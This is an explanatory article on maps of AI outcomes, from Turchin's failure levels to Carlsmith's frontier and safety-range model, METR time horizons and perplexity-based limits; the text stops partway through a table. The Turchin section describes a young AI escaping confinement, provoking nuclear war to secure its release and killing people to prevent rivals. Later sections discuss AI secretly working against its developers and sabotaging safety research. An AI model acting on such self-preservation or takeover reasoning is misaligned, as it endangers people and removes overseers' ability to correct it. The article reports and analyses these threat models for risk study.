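# Diagrams and scenario maps of AI outcomes as capability grows

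## What is a map of AI outcomes, and how is one read?

A map of AI outcomes is a diagram of how the development of artificial intelligence might turn out, usually in relation to how capable the systems become. Researchers, companies and governments draw these maps to compare possible futures, and often to argue for a decision today, such as holding back a powerful system until its makers know how to run it safely. Most maps are one of four kinds. A line places outcomes along a scale of capability. A plane uses two quantities as axes and shows a path across them. A tree shows how each event could lead to different later events. A scenario grid combines the ways a few uncertainties could resolve into a handful of scenarios, which are descriptions of how events could unfold.

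### The words on the labels

Capability is what a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, also includes in the term how competently the system performs a task and under which conditions. The same model will usually do better with an internet connection and a day to work than with neither, so even a single dot on a capability scale depends on the choice of test.

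Most scales end at superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), which requires AI to be significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Two maps may therefore place the label "superintelligence" at different points on the scale.

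What an AI system does depends on its alignment as well as its capability. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues note that the intentions may also be those of a community or of society as a whole, and whether a system counts as aligned can depend on whose intentions are used. For example, a model that helps a fraudster write convincing emails is well aligned with its user but badly aligned with nearly everyone else.

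Many diagrams use one mark for both development and deployment. Development is building a system, from collecting data through training and testing, and deployment is putting it to use. A model that its developer never deploys can still do harm, for instance if someone steals a copy, but most of the benefits come only after deployment.

A trajectory is the path that the world, or one developer, takes through a diagram as AI develops. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum et al., 2019) uses the word on a larger scale, for the path of civilisation over its entire future. Its types include paths on which life stays broadly as it is and paths on which people settle space.

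The worst region on many maps is labelled "existential catastrophe", which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists four kinds of existential catastrophe, including extinction and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A world that halted technical progress forever would count, and anyone who argues for delay has to take that into account.

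Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Even if everyone survived, the loss could be about as bad as extinction. Greaves also notes that people living just after such a takeover could not be sure it was permanent, so under a definition based only on how things finally turn out, they could not yet tell whether the catastrophe had happened. Diagrams leave out this uncertainty. They give catastrophe a sharp border and treat it as an absorbing state, a term from probability theory for an outcome that nobody can leave after reaching it.

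### One decision, drawn four ways

Suppose a company called Halden sells a model that can do a programmer's work for a day at a time. It has now trained a stronger one, which can carry a project for a month and is far better at finding security flaws in other people's software. Halden's safety staff have found gaps in the safeguards that are meant to stop customers from using the model for break-ins. The board must choose between releasing it now and holding it for six months. (The company and all its numbers are invented.)

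A **line** shows the board a scale from narrow tools on the left to superintelligence on the right. One mark stands for the model on sale and another, further right, for the new one. The safety staff have put a third mark between them, where they think the present safeguards stop being enough, so a director can see at a glance that the new model is past that point. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar diagram in the 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, with one mark for how far a developer has gone and another for how far it could go safely. Turchin's *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels* is a line with more points. It places possible disasters at successive levels of AI development, from before a system starts to improve itself, through the period when it is doing so, to after it has taken over the world.

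The map can be read at a glance because it leaves things out. Halden's new model has improved enormously at one dangerous skill and moderately at others, and a single scale cannot show that. The map also doesn't show how probable a break-in is, how bad it would be, or what rival companies are doing. Carlsmith lists most of these omissions among the simplifications in his own picture, which also leaves out the distinction between development and deployment that Halden's board is deciding about.

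A **plane** adds a second quantity. Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing in 2020 for the research group Convergence, use as axes the world's distance from an unfriendly superintelligence and its distance from a friendly one that would secure the future. A low number on either axis means that outcome is close. When either distance falls below zero, that outcome has arrived and the path ends.

Halden's staff might measure both distances in years of research work. Suppose the world starts 1,000 researcher-years from the bad outcome and 1,500 from the good one. They estimate that immediate release would spur rivals but also pay for some safety research, moving the world to 800 and 1,400. Holding the model back while they study it would move the world to 950 and 1,400. Both arrows bring the world equally close to the good outcome, but release brings it much closer to the bad one. A single line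 could not show that comparison. The arrows don't show, however, that one move takes a month and the other takes six. The comparison also depends on the unit, and a different one could make the two arrows look much more alike. Shovelain and Kristoffersson suggest several units, including work hours, computing time and probability, and say that one has to choose before the space is fully specified.

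A **tree** breaks an outcome into events. Barrett and Baum use fault trees, which come from fields such as nuclear power plant safety. The analyst writes the outcome to avoid at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with logic gates. An AND gate means that every cause must be present, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Halden's tree would have "an attacker uses our model to shut down a hospital" at the top. An AND gate beneath it would join three conditions: the model can find a usable flaw, somebody wants to use it, and the safeguards fail. The third condition would have its own OR gate, because an attacker might trick the safeguards or steal the model and run it without them. Barrett and Baum also use decision boxes, borrowed from influence diagrams. "Hold for six months" would be a decision box, with an arrow to "an attacker tricks the safeguards" but not to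 "an attacker steals the model".

That missing arrow is the most useful part of the drawing, because it shows the board that waiting alone does nothing about theft. But the tree contains only ways for things to go wrong, so it leaves out the patients whom a better model might have helped during those six months. Other trees run forwards, from a decision to its possible results, and can include good outcomes as well as bad.

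The board would build a **scenario grid** from two uncertain factors that it cannot control. A guide from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) describes the usual method, in which planners put one driver of change on each axis, name its opposite extremes, and write a scenario for each of the four quadrants. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses this method, with progress in AI on one axis and the development of workers' skills on the other. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, report that researchers have called this the standard approach in scenario planning, but that practitioners interpret it quite differently.

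Halden might draw a map with the speed of its rivals on one axis and the strength of its safeguards on the other. If rivals catch up within six months and the safeguards would have held anyway, waiting loses customers and makes nobody safer. If rivals are slow and the safeguards would have failed, waiting looks wise. If rivals are quick and everybody's safeguards are poor, waiting prevents only the damage Halden itself would have caused. The board can use the map to test its plan against conditions it might have preferred not to think about. The map doesn't show which quadrant Halden will end up in, and it leaves out cases in the middle.

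A map can also leave out outcomes when one of its axes combines two variables. The UNDP guide gives the pace of AI adoption as a sample axis, running from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". Adoption that is fast but unequal is plausible, yet it has no place on this axis.

With more than two uncertainties, the combinations multiply and most have to be discarded. For the first version of the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures for British policymakers, the team began with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

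### Capability or the calendar

Halden's line shows capability on the horizontal axis and has no dates. If the board puts dates on that axis and moves capability to the vertical one, the same facts form a rising curve. The board can use the line to ask what happens at a given level of capability, and the curve to ask when AI will reach that level.

Time and capability don't convert easily into each other, because progress is uneven. Shovelain and Kristoffersson warn that the same length of path can take more or less time, and that the world may advance quickly after a few insights and then slowly. Progress can also be fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that leading models complete on their own about half the time. According to the Government Office for Science, that length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February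 2026, a 180-fold increase in under two years. If a company had promised in March 2024 to review its safeguards in two years, the review would have come after that entire rise, whereas a promise to review them once models could handle one-hour tasks would have brought the review partway through.

Companies make promises of the second sort, which Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. The developer commits to taking a stated measure if a system reaches a stated threshold. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such documents typically take this form. If-then commitments don't require a forecast of dates, but they do require a test that detects when a model crosses the threshold.

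Governments plan budgets and training programmes by year, so their scenarios tend to fix the date and let capability vary. The UK Government Office for Science does this for 2030, as does the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, whose four scenarios run from stalled to accelerated progress. AI 2027, a well-known scenario from 2025, goes further and has a date for each episode. The range of capability has to be wide, since Bengio and colleagues found it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. The capability scale also depends on the date chosen. In the UK scenarios, a score of 1 out of 5 still stands for systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and it would mean something else in a set of scenarios for 2035.

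The choice of axis matters in arguments about delay. Halden's six months appear as a flat stretch in the curve on a calendar axis, but they don't appear on a capability axis because the mark for the model on sale stays where it is. Someone using the second diagram to argue for waiting must point to something else that moves in the meantime, such as the mark for the capability level at which safeguards stop being enough.

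### Possible, likely, advisable

People use the same drawing to make claims of very different strength. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by whether their users want to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target they have already set. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match these questions to probable, possible and preferable futures.

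Most maps of AI outcomes strictly support only claims about what is possible, the weakest kind of claim. A critic can refute such a claim only by showing that the events contradict each other or cannot occur; it is not enough that they seem unlikely. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, hold that although humanity cannot know the future directly, it can map it with exhaustive taxonomies. That is a demanding standard, and Barrett and Baum include a catch-all branch for designs of self-improving AI that fit none of their categories.

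Claims about likelihood need numbers, or at least a ranking, and evidence to support them. Two branches of equal thickness can look equally likely, and four quadrants of equal size can look like a one-in-four chance each, though the person who drew them may not have intended this. The Government Office for Science puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work, and its experts chose the original five futures for their variety, so "one scenario in five ends badly" does not mean a 20% risk. It is also a mistake to treat a missing number as zero because, as Bostrom points out, a risk that is hard to quantify is not necessarily negligible.

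Deciding what should be done requires both the likelihoods of the outcomes and a judgement of what matters. Even a map that shows how to reach a target doesn't show whether the target is worth the sacrifices needed to reach it. Bostrom proposes that people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Suppose Halden's directors agree that a six-month wait would very slightly lower the chance of such a catastrophe, but would also deprive some hospital patients of a better diagnosis. A director who applies the rule strictly will vote to wait, while one who gives the patients more weight may vote to release, even though they agree about everything on the diagram.

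## Where on the capability scale do safety, benefit and catastrophe lie?

Alexey Turchin first presented a draft of his map of AI failures at a Moscow meetup in June 2015. Every failure on its scale of AI development could cause human extinction. He thought extinction was unlikely before an AI could improve itself, but still found several ways it could happen. During the takeoff, when an AI is rapidly improving itself, the danger comes from the methods it uses to escape its makers' confinement. An AI that already controls the world may pursue a goal that is plainly bad for people, or one that is well-meant but flawed. It may also stop working later, which is dangerous if everything depends on it by then.

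An AI's position on this scale can matter more than its goal, because many goals are harmless only on a small scale. A thousand paperclips are useful and a trillion are useless, but 10³⁰ of them, at a gram each, would weigh more than a hundred Earths. A paperclip-making AI could keep the same goal from one end of the scale to the other, so people watching for a change of goal would never see one. This is a problem for an argument that Turchin considered and credits to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which is that an AI would probably acquire a bad goal before it was clever enough to hide it, so people would have a short time to notice.

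### A different disaster at each level

Turchin and David Denkenberger developed the idea in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, published in *AI & Society* in 2018. They argue that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of AI power, and they count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe. The rows of their main table are levels of power, and the columns show whose action causes the disaster, such as a careless programmer, a terrorist, a company that accepts a small risk of disaster for a large profit, or the AI itself. The row suggests how long people have to prepare, and the column suggests whom they need to watch.

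| Level | What the AI is like | Examples of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Strong in one domain, or able to run a robot, but unable to improve itself | A virus takes over cars, aircraft and power stations; a robot army receives a wrong command; terrorists use AI to design pathogens |
| Young AI | Somewhat above human level and already improving itself | The AI starts a nuclear war so that its operators will release it; it kills people to stop them from building a rival |
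| Mature AI | In control of the Earth, and later perhaps of much more | The AI takes the planet apart for materials; it fights another AI; it halts, and every system that it runs halts too |

The middle row, for young AI, was new. A young AI has to act quickly because its owners could switch it off and another AI could overtake it. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect an AI built to make paperclips and a truly benevolent one to behave almost identically at this stage. Each would first secure its own survival, and the benevolent one would choose a gentler method only if that didn't endanger its eventual success.

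An early AI would also have crude tools. It might be able to provoke a war or make a fairly simple bioweapon, whereas a stronger AI with its own advanced technology could probably take over the world without killing anyone. More capability could therefore mean fewer deaths from this danger, which a diagram that shades steadily from green on the left to red on the right can't show.

The number of competitors also affects which disaster is likely. Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that about 100 teams were trying to build general AI and that all of them were within two years of one another. If their successes were evenly spaced over those two years, one would come about every seven days (730 days ÷ 100). A week may be too short for the first AI to gain a decisive lead, in which case several would take off together and the main danger would be a war between them. The numbers are guesses, but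 the example shows how two worlds at the same level of capability can face different catastrophes.

Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that risk peaks between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one AI, or a group of them, gains global power. They expect it to fall afterwards because they think a late halt is improbable. They leave the relative probabilities of the various risks to future work, so they judged where the peak lies rather than calculating it. The fall also follows partly from their definition of the last level, in which a mature AI has already taken over, so the dangers of the takeover are past whether or not anyone survived them.

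Much of the paper is now a record of what people expected in 2018. It describes a computer virus with limited AI that could write convincing phishing emails, and cites the text generators of the time as evidence that this was feasible. It assumes that such a program would be superhuman at one or two tasks and poor at everything else. General-purpose language models have since made that assumption outdated. The paper's dates come from a 2017 survey in which researchers estimated that robots with some command of language could arrive as early as 2024 and that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2061.

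The column on catastrophes that happen because no powerful AI exists has aged better. The paper warns that if people put off building one for decades out of fear, there might be nothing to control other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. On the paper's scale, the world cannot stop at any level of capability, including the present one, and be safe from everything.

### The frontier and the safety range

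Joe Carlsmith's diagram in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* uses the same kind of scale as Turchin's, but applies it to a particular developer rather than the whole world. The scale puts the power of AI systems on one rough dimension, which covers both what they can do and what their developers give them access to. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI that the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful AI that it could build or deploy safely. As long as the frontier stays within the range, the developer keeps control of its systems.

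To reach superintelligence safely, the developer has to extend the range to include superintelligence and build nothing outside the range before then. Carlsmith compares this with advising someone climbing Everest to keep going up and not fall.

The diagram is compatible with any view of how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will put the limit of the safety range very high, and someone who thinks AI is safe by default won't draw a limit at all. The range also depends on how much risk counts as safe. A developer that accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing control will have a longer range than one that accepts only one in a million, even with identical safeguards. Carlsmith says the model works with any standard of safety, as long as one is fixed.

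The model mainly places benefits further up the capability scale. Carlsmith calls it "victory" if people avoid losing control of AI and also gain the main benefits of superintelligence. If they keep control but give up some of those benefits, he calls it "costly non-failure", which he thinks people should accept if they must. A developer that stops for good at the edge of its safety range would be choosing costly non-failure.

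Three "security factors" determine whether the frontier stays within the range. Safety progress extends the range. It includes better control over an AI's motives and limits on what it could do if those motives were bad. Risk evaluation locates the frontier and the range and forecasts where the next step would put them, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities. Capability restraint holds the frontier back when necessary. It can come from one company's caution, an agreement between companies, or a government that limits access to computing power.

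Carlsmith illustrates safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint with an expedition through a dark cave. Patches of slime on the rock give off poison gas if anyone touches them. A heat lamp can melt the slime harmlessly, but the explorers have only a weak torch to find it with. The lamp represents safety progress, the torch represents risk evaluation, and the ability to stand still until the way is clear represents restraint. The three depend on one another, so explorers with an excellent lamp but no torch will still step in the slime.

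Each AI developer has its own capability frontier and its own range of capability it can handle safely, so a careless company can lose control of its AI even if a careful one does everything right. Fear of losing ground to rivals also tempts each developer to take larger risks. But some measures extend the safe range for every developer, such as published safety research or better defences against rogue AI in the wider world.

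### A worked crossing

Suppose one developer's frontier is at 50 on an invented scale and gains 10 points a year, while its safety range reaches 70 and gains 5 points a year. After *t* years the frontier is at 50 + 10*t* and the range reaches 70 + 5*t*, so the frontier catches up after four years, when both are at 90. Now suppose the developer pauses for the first year, so the frontier stays at 50 while the safety researchers keep working.

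| Year | Safety range | Frontier without a pause | Frontier with a pause in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| 3 | 85 | 80 | 70 |
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 5 | 95 | 100 | 90 |
| 6 | 100 | 110 | 100 |

The one-year pause adds two years of safety, moving the crossing from year 4 to year 6 and from level 90 to level 100. It adds two years because it keeps the frontier 10 points lower than it would have been, and the gap closes at only 5 points a year. The lines still cross because the pause doesn't change either growth rate, and the frontier still grows faster.

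If the safety researchers had also stopped work during the pause, the crossing would have come in year 5, at the old level of 90. The pause would only have delayed it by a year.

To prevent the crossing altogether, the developer would have to make the two rates equal. It could double the speed of safety work or advance only every second year, so that the frontier gained an average of 5 points a year. In this simple version, the timing of a pause makes no difference as long as it comes before the crossing. A one-year pause in the fourth year, with the frontier at 80, would also move the crossing to year 6. Timing does matter once AI systems do some of the research.

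### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *AI for AI safety*, replaces the steady rates with two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which are better still at developing the next ones. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already run safely to improve the three security factors, which gives them safe access to more capable AI. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to keep the capability loop in check, either by extending the safe range fast enough or by strengthening people's ability to hold back the capability frontier.

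In 2025, researchers were already using AI for some of this work, such as screening other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating and labeling the parts of neural networks. Carlsmith hopes AI will go further and carry out whole alignment research projects, from proposing ideas to running experiments and criticizing the results. AI could also help with the other two factors, for example by making risk forecasts more accurate or helping rival governments verify that each is keeping to an agreement.

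The two ways of keeping up partly conflict. A developer that stops advancing its capability frontier also stops giving its safety researchers better AI, so the safety loop stalls too. Carlsmith acknowledges this in a footnote.

Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the capability zone where a pause does the most good. In this zone, AI is capable enough to radically improve the security factors, if people can get it to do the work, but has no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. The plan is to reach this zone, stay there as long as possible, and use the time for a great deal of AI-assisted safety work. Better countermeasures, which AI can help build, can raise the zone's upper limit.

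The earlier example shows why the timing of a pause matters. Suppose that AI at level 80 can do research, and that both rates double from then on, to 20 points a year for the frontier and 10 for the range. Without a pause, the frontier reaches 80 in year 3 and meets the range six months later, at 90. Pausing for the first year moves the crossing to year 5, at level 100. If the developer instead pauses for a year when the frontier reaches 80, the crossing comes in year 5½, at level 110, because AI helps the safety researchers extend the range by 10 points during the pause instead of 5.

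The later pause is also riskier because it begins at level 80, only 5 points below the range, while the first-year pause begins 20 points below it. If the developer plans to pause at level 80 but stops six months late, it will already have crossed into the range.

Carlsmith recognises this danger, and says that people are right to distrust a plan to race towards the brink and brake at the last moment. He also doubts the premise that the world is capable of only a fixed amount of restraint. An early pause might make a later one easier, because governments and companies would have practised coordinating and would already have some of the necessary institutions. For these reasons he offers the sweet spot only as a possible focus for restraint.

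### Beyond the sweet spot

Carlsmith calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone". AI systems there could disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. A developer can be within its safety range in this zone only if it has learned to control what its systems are motivated to do, because locks and monitoring are no longer enough. Carlsmith expects, though not with certainty, that people will eventually need this kind of control if they build superintelligent agents.

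The danger within the zone is lower if a takeover would require thousands of AI systems to cooperate on a difficult plan, and higher if a single system could do it in many different ways. Carlsmith thinks arguments about AI risk too often focus on the second case.

The sweet spot may not exist. Any AI capable enough to transform safety research might also be able to disempower humanity, in which case the two conditions would never hold together. Or the sweet spot may exist but be too narrow to use. If it ran from 80 to 90 on the invented scale, and frontier AI gained 20 points a year, AI would pass through it in six months. People might also fail to recognise that they had reached it.

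Even with enough time, the AI might not help much. People may be unable to judge whether an AI's safety research is good, in which case they couldn't train it to do better. An AI that wanted power might also deliberately do poor work on safety while working well on everything else. Carlsmith regards these two problems as the fundamental objections to the plan, along with the possibility that any AI capable enough to help would also be capable enough to take over.

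The practical objections seem at least as serious for the worked example. I assumed that both rates double at level 80, but AI might speed up capability research well before it can do much for safety. Companies might also choose not to spend enough on safety even when AI could help. Carlsmith later examined the case of alignment research in more detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research*.

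Despite this, he does not give up on the safety loop. He thinks any strategy that relies entirely on restraint or on human researchers has a heavy burden of proof, because it would give up the most powerful tool available before anyone had seriously tried it. He still considers restraint extremely important, and a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, discusses it within the same three-factor framework.

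### Wentworth's objections

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, criticised the framework in comments on Carlsmith's essay, but he wrote that its single dimension, though obviously too simple, is acceptable in a toy model as long as people remember that it is one. Carlsmith defends the model by saying that it extends naturally to many dimensions, where the aim is to stay out of the unsafe regions.

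The safety range troubled Wentworth more, because it could mean several things. It might be the most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right by the best current understanding. He thinks no company of more than about ten people has ever done that in a new field. It might be the most capable AI that the company could deploy safely given how well its staff actually work together. Or it might be the most capable AI that the company could aim for and survive.

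The choice can change when the frontier crosses the range. Suppose the range of 70 in the first example assumes faultless work, and ordinary mistakes reduce it to 60. With the same rates of growth, the frontier would cross it in year 2 instead of year 4. The result also depends on which models count. The frontier of Halden, the invented company whose board is deciding whether to release a new model, may already be past the range if trained models count, but still within it if only released models do.

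Carlsmith replied that the earlier essay had mentioned these complications, including the difference between being able to develop AI safely and choosing to do so. He had tried more elaborate versions and preferred the simple one. That is a fair defence of a toy model, but anyone using the diagram to argue for a particular decision still has to say which safety range they mean.

Wentworth also asked whose frontier and whose range the diagram shows, since humanity's survival depends on everybody's. Carlsmith pointed to the passage where he had discussed several developers. They disagreed more plainly about whether to treat the two quantities separately. Wentworth argued that the frontier and the range influence each other, and that one could just as well track their average and their difference. Carlsmith found it natural to separate them, because risk grows as the frontier advances and safety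 has to keep up.

The worked example partly supports both views. The date of the crossing depends only on the gap between the two lines and the speed at which it closes, which supports Wentworth's use of the difference. But the gap alone doesn't show that the pause raised the crossing point from 90 to 100, and that increase matters to a developer that wants the benefits of more capable AI.

Carlsmith's essay groups objections to using AI for safety into categories. Wentworth agreed that the objections people raise fall roughly into those groups. His broadest complaint was that the groups mostly reflect the social dynamics of the debate about AI and are only loosely connected to how future AI systems will behave. A list of the ways the plan might actually fail could look quite different.

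Carlsmith accepted that his series risked being too anchored to the existing discussion. He also agreed that it is generally better to write about ways of failing than about objections, and asked what the essay had left out or got wrong. I think Wentworth's complaint gives readers reason to doubt that the list is complete, but it doesn't show that anything on the list is mistaken. An AI that sabotages safety research would be a problem even if no one had argued about it.

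### Is there a safety loop?

Some critics reject the safety loop itself. Carlsmith describes a group who think AI will be unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment, so humans must make that progress before they can use AI to help. By his account, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further in early 2024. They held that humans shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of ability and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, which would probably require a long global pause.

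MIRI's *The problem* (2025) introduces AI as an extinction threat. In the online discussion of it, a contributor to the piece, speaking personally, said that there is obviously a capability loop but no safety loop in the same sense. The contributor saw no reason to think that AI would be as useful for safety as for capability, or that safety research had less work left to do. Each advance in capability would therefore tend to widen the gap between the two. The contributor thought that only a halt or a technical barrier to further progress was likely to give safety an advantage.

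Another participant replied with a rough estimate. If a company had AI systems that surpassed top human experts at research and were aligned well enough to try hard at safety work, the systems might supply 3 million worker-years of labour a year and run at 50 times human speed. If the company devoted a fifth of that labour to safety, the systems would do about as much safety work in two months as 10,000 leading experts could do in eight years. The participant argued that things would then go wrong only if AI advanced extremely fast or alignment was very difficult.

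The critic objected that this assumes aligned AI at the start, which is the point in dispute. The participant conceded that the first step could fail, and put the chance that such systems would secretly work against their developers at perhaps 40% if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. Both sides accept that a great deal of AI labour would help if people could trust it, but they disagree about whether methods descended from today's can make the first generation of AIs that do research trustworthy.

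The answer affects when a developer should pause. Suppose the critic is right, and at level 80 the frontier speeds up to 20 points a year while the range continues to gain 5. Without a pause, the crossing comes four months after the frontier reaches 80. A one-year pause delays the crossing by 16 months. The delay is the same whether the developer pauses in the first year or at level 80, because the stronger AI gives the safety researchers no extra help. The developer then has no reason to save the pause for the sweet spot, and pausing earlier leaves more room for error.

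## Can AI capability be measured on one scale?

The worked examples put a developer's frontier at 50 or 80 on an invented scale. To draw the same diagram for real systems, a developer needs a unit of capability and a test that measures systems in that unit. Wentworth accepted a single dimension in a toy model, but by late 2026 AI companies were discussing real limits on development based partly on one number. Two candidate measures are the length of the tasks a model can complete and how accurately it predicts text.

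### The length of a task

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a ten-hour horizon may therefore take only twenty minutes to finish a task that would take a person ten hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times in five.

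To estimate the horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then runs each model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the probability of success at each task length. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

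Suppose a model has even odds of completing a task that takes a person 16 hours, and its odds double whenever the task is half as long. Its odds are then 2 to 1 at 8 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so the model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only 4 hours. For a 99% chance, the task would have to take a person less than 10 minutes.

The slope of that curve is invented, but METR's graph did show about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, measured at a 50% success rate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that 50% is a low bar and that nobody had data for 95% or 99%. The 16-hour figure is the wrong one for a hospital that needs the right answer nearly every time.

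Even so, time horizons are growing quickly. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) recounts its earlier finding that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration in 2024.

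The full title of the November update says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the models pass too many of the tasks, and a curve can show where a model starts to fail only if it fails enough of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but somebody has to time people doing them. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of skilled work, and the models improve in the meantime.

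Changing the tasks also changes the results. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised task set in January, the estimates shifted somewhat, but most stayed within their old intervals.

A harder problem is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes through the differences that METR itself lists: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

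Records of real work suggest that the graph overstates AI capability, but not that it is meaningless. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A 50% horizon on that work would be two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google and argues that the gap between them is growing. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers may hand over harder work as their agents improve. Still, a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for three days.

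### The accuracy of a prediction

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They favour basing the limits on perplexity, a measure that involves no tasks, alongside other evaluations. They call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and at the first limit the main question would be whether people can still monitor what a model does. The limits could move as safeguards and human abilities improve.

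Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that does come next, its penalty is −ln(*p*), which is small when *p* is close to 1.

If a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the penalties are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, 1.04, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. The perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely options for each token.

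Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, has a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set, which is the company's own internal code. GPT-4 has about 0.91, and the first OpenAI model to produce a stream of groundbreaking results in mathematics had about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the three models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. The difference between GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently, and the model that could solve open mathematical problems is therefore ten percentage points.

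Pachocki argues that benchmarks stop being informative within a few years, whereas progress on prediction is likely to stay informative. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. A safety limit on perplexity has the advantage that it could apply to a dangerous ability nobody had thought to test for. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named no first limit and no date. The number 0.76 also doesn't show how far a model is above or below a person, which is what the limits are meant to restrict.

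Comparing models from different companies is also awkward, partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average penalty of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average of 1.0. Both have a total penalty of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but the first has the better log-perplexity. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's AI chief as saying other companies might have to report the penalty per byte of text instead.

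### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, loss misses much of what makes a model capable. It describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it succeeds at tasks, which can make it much more capable without changing the loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The figures compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

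| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
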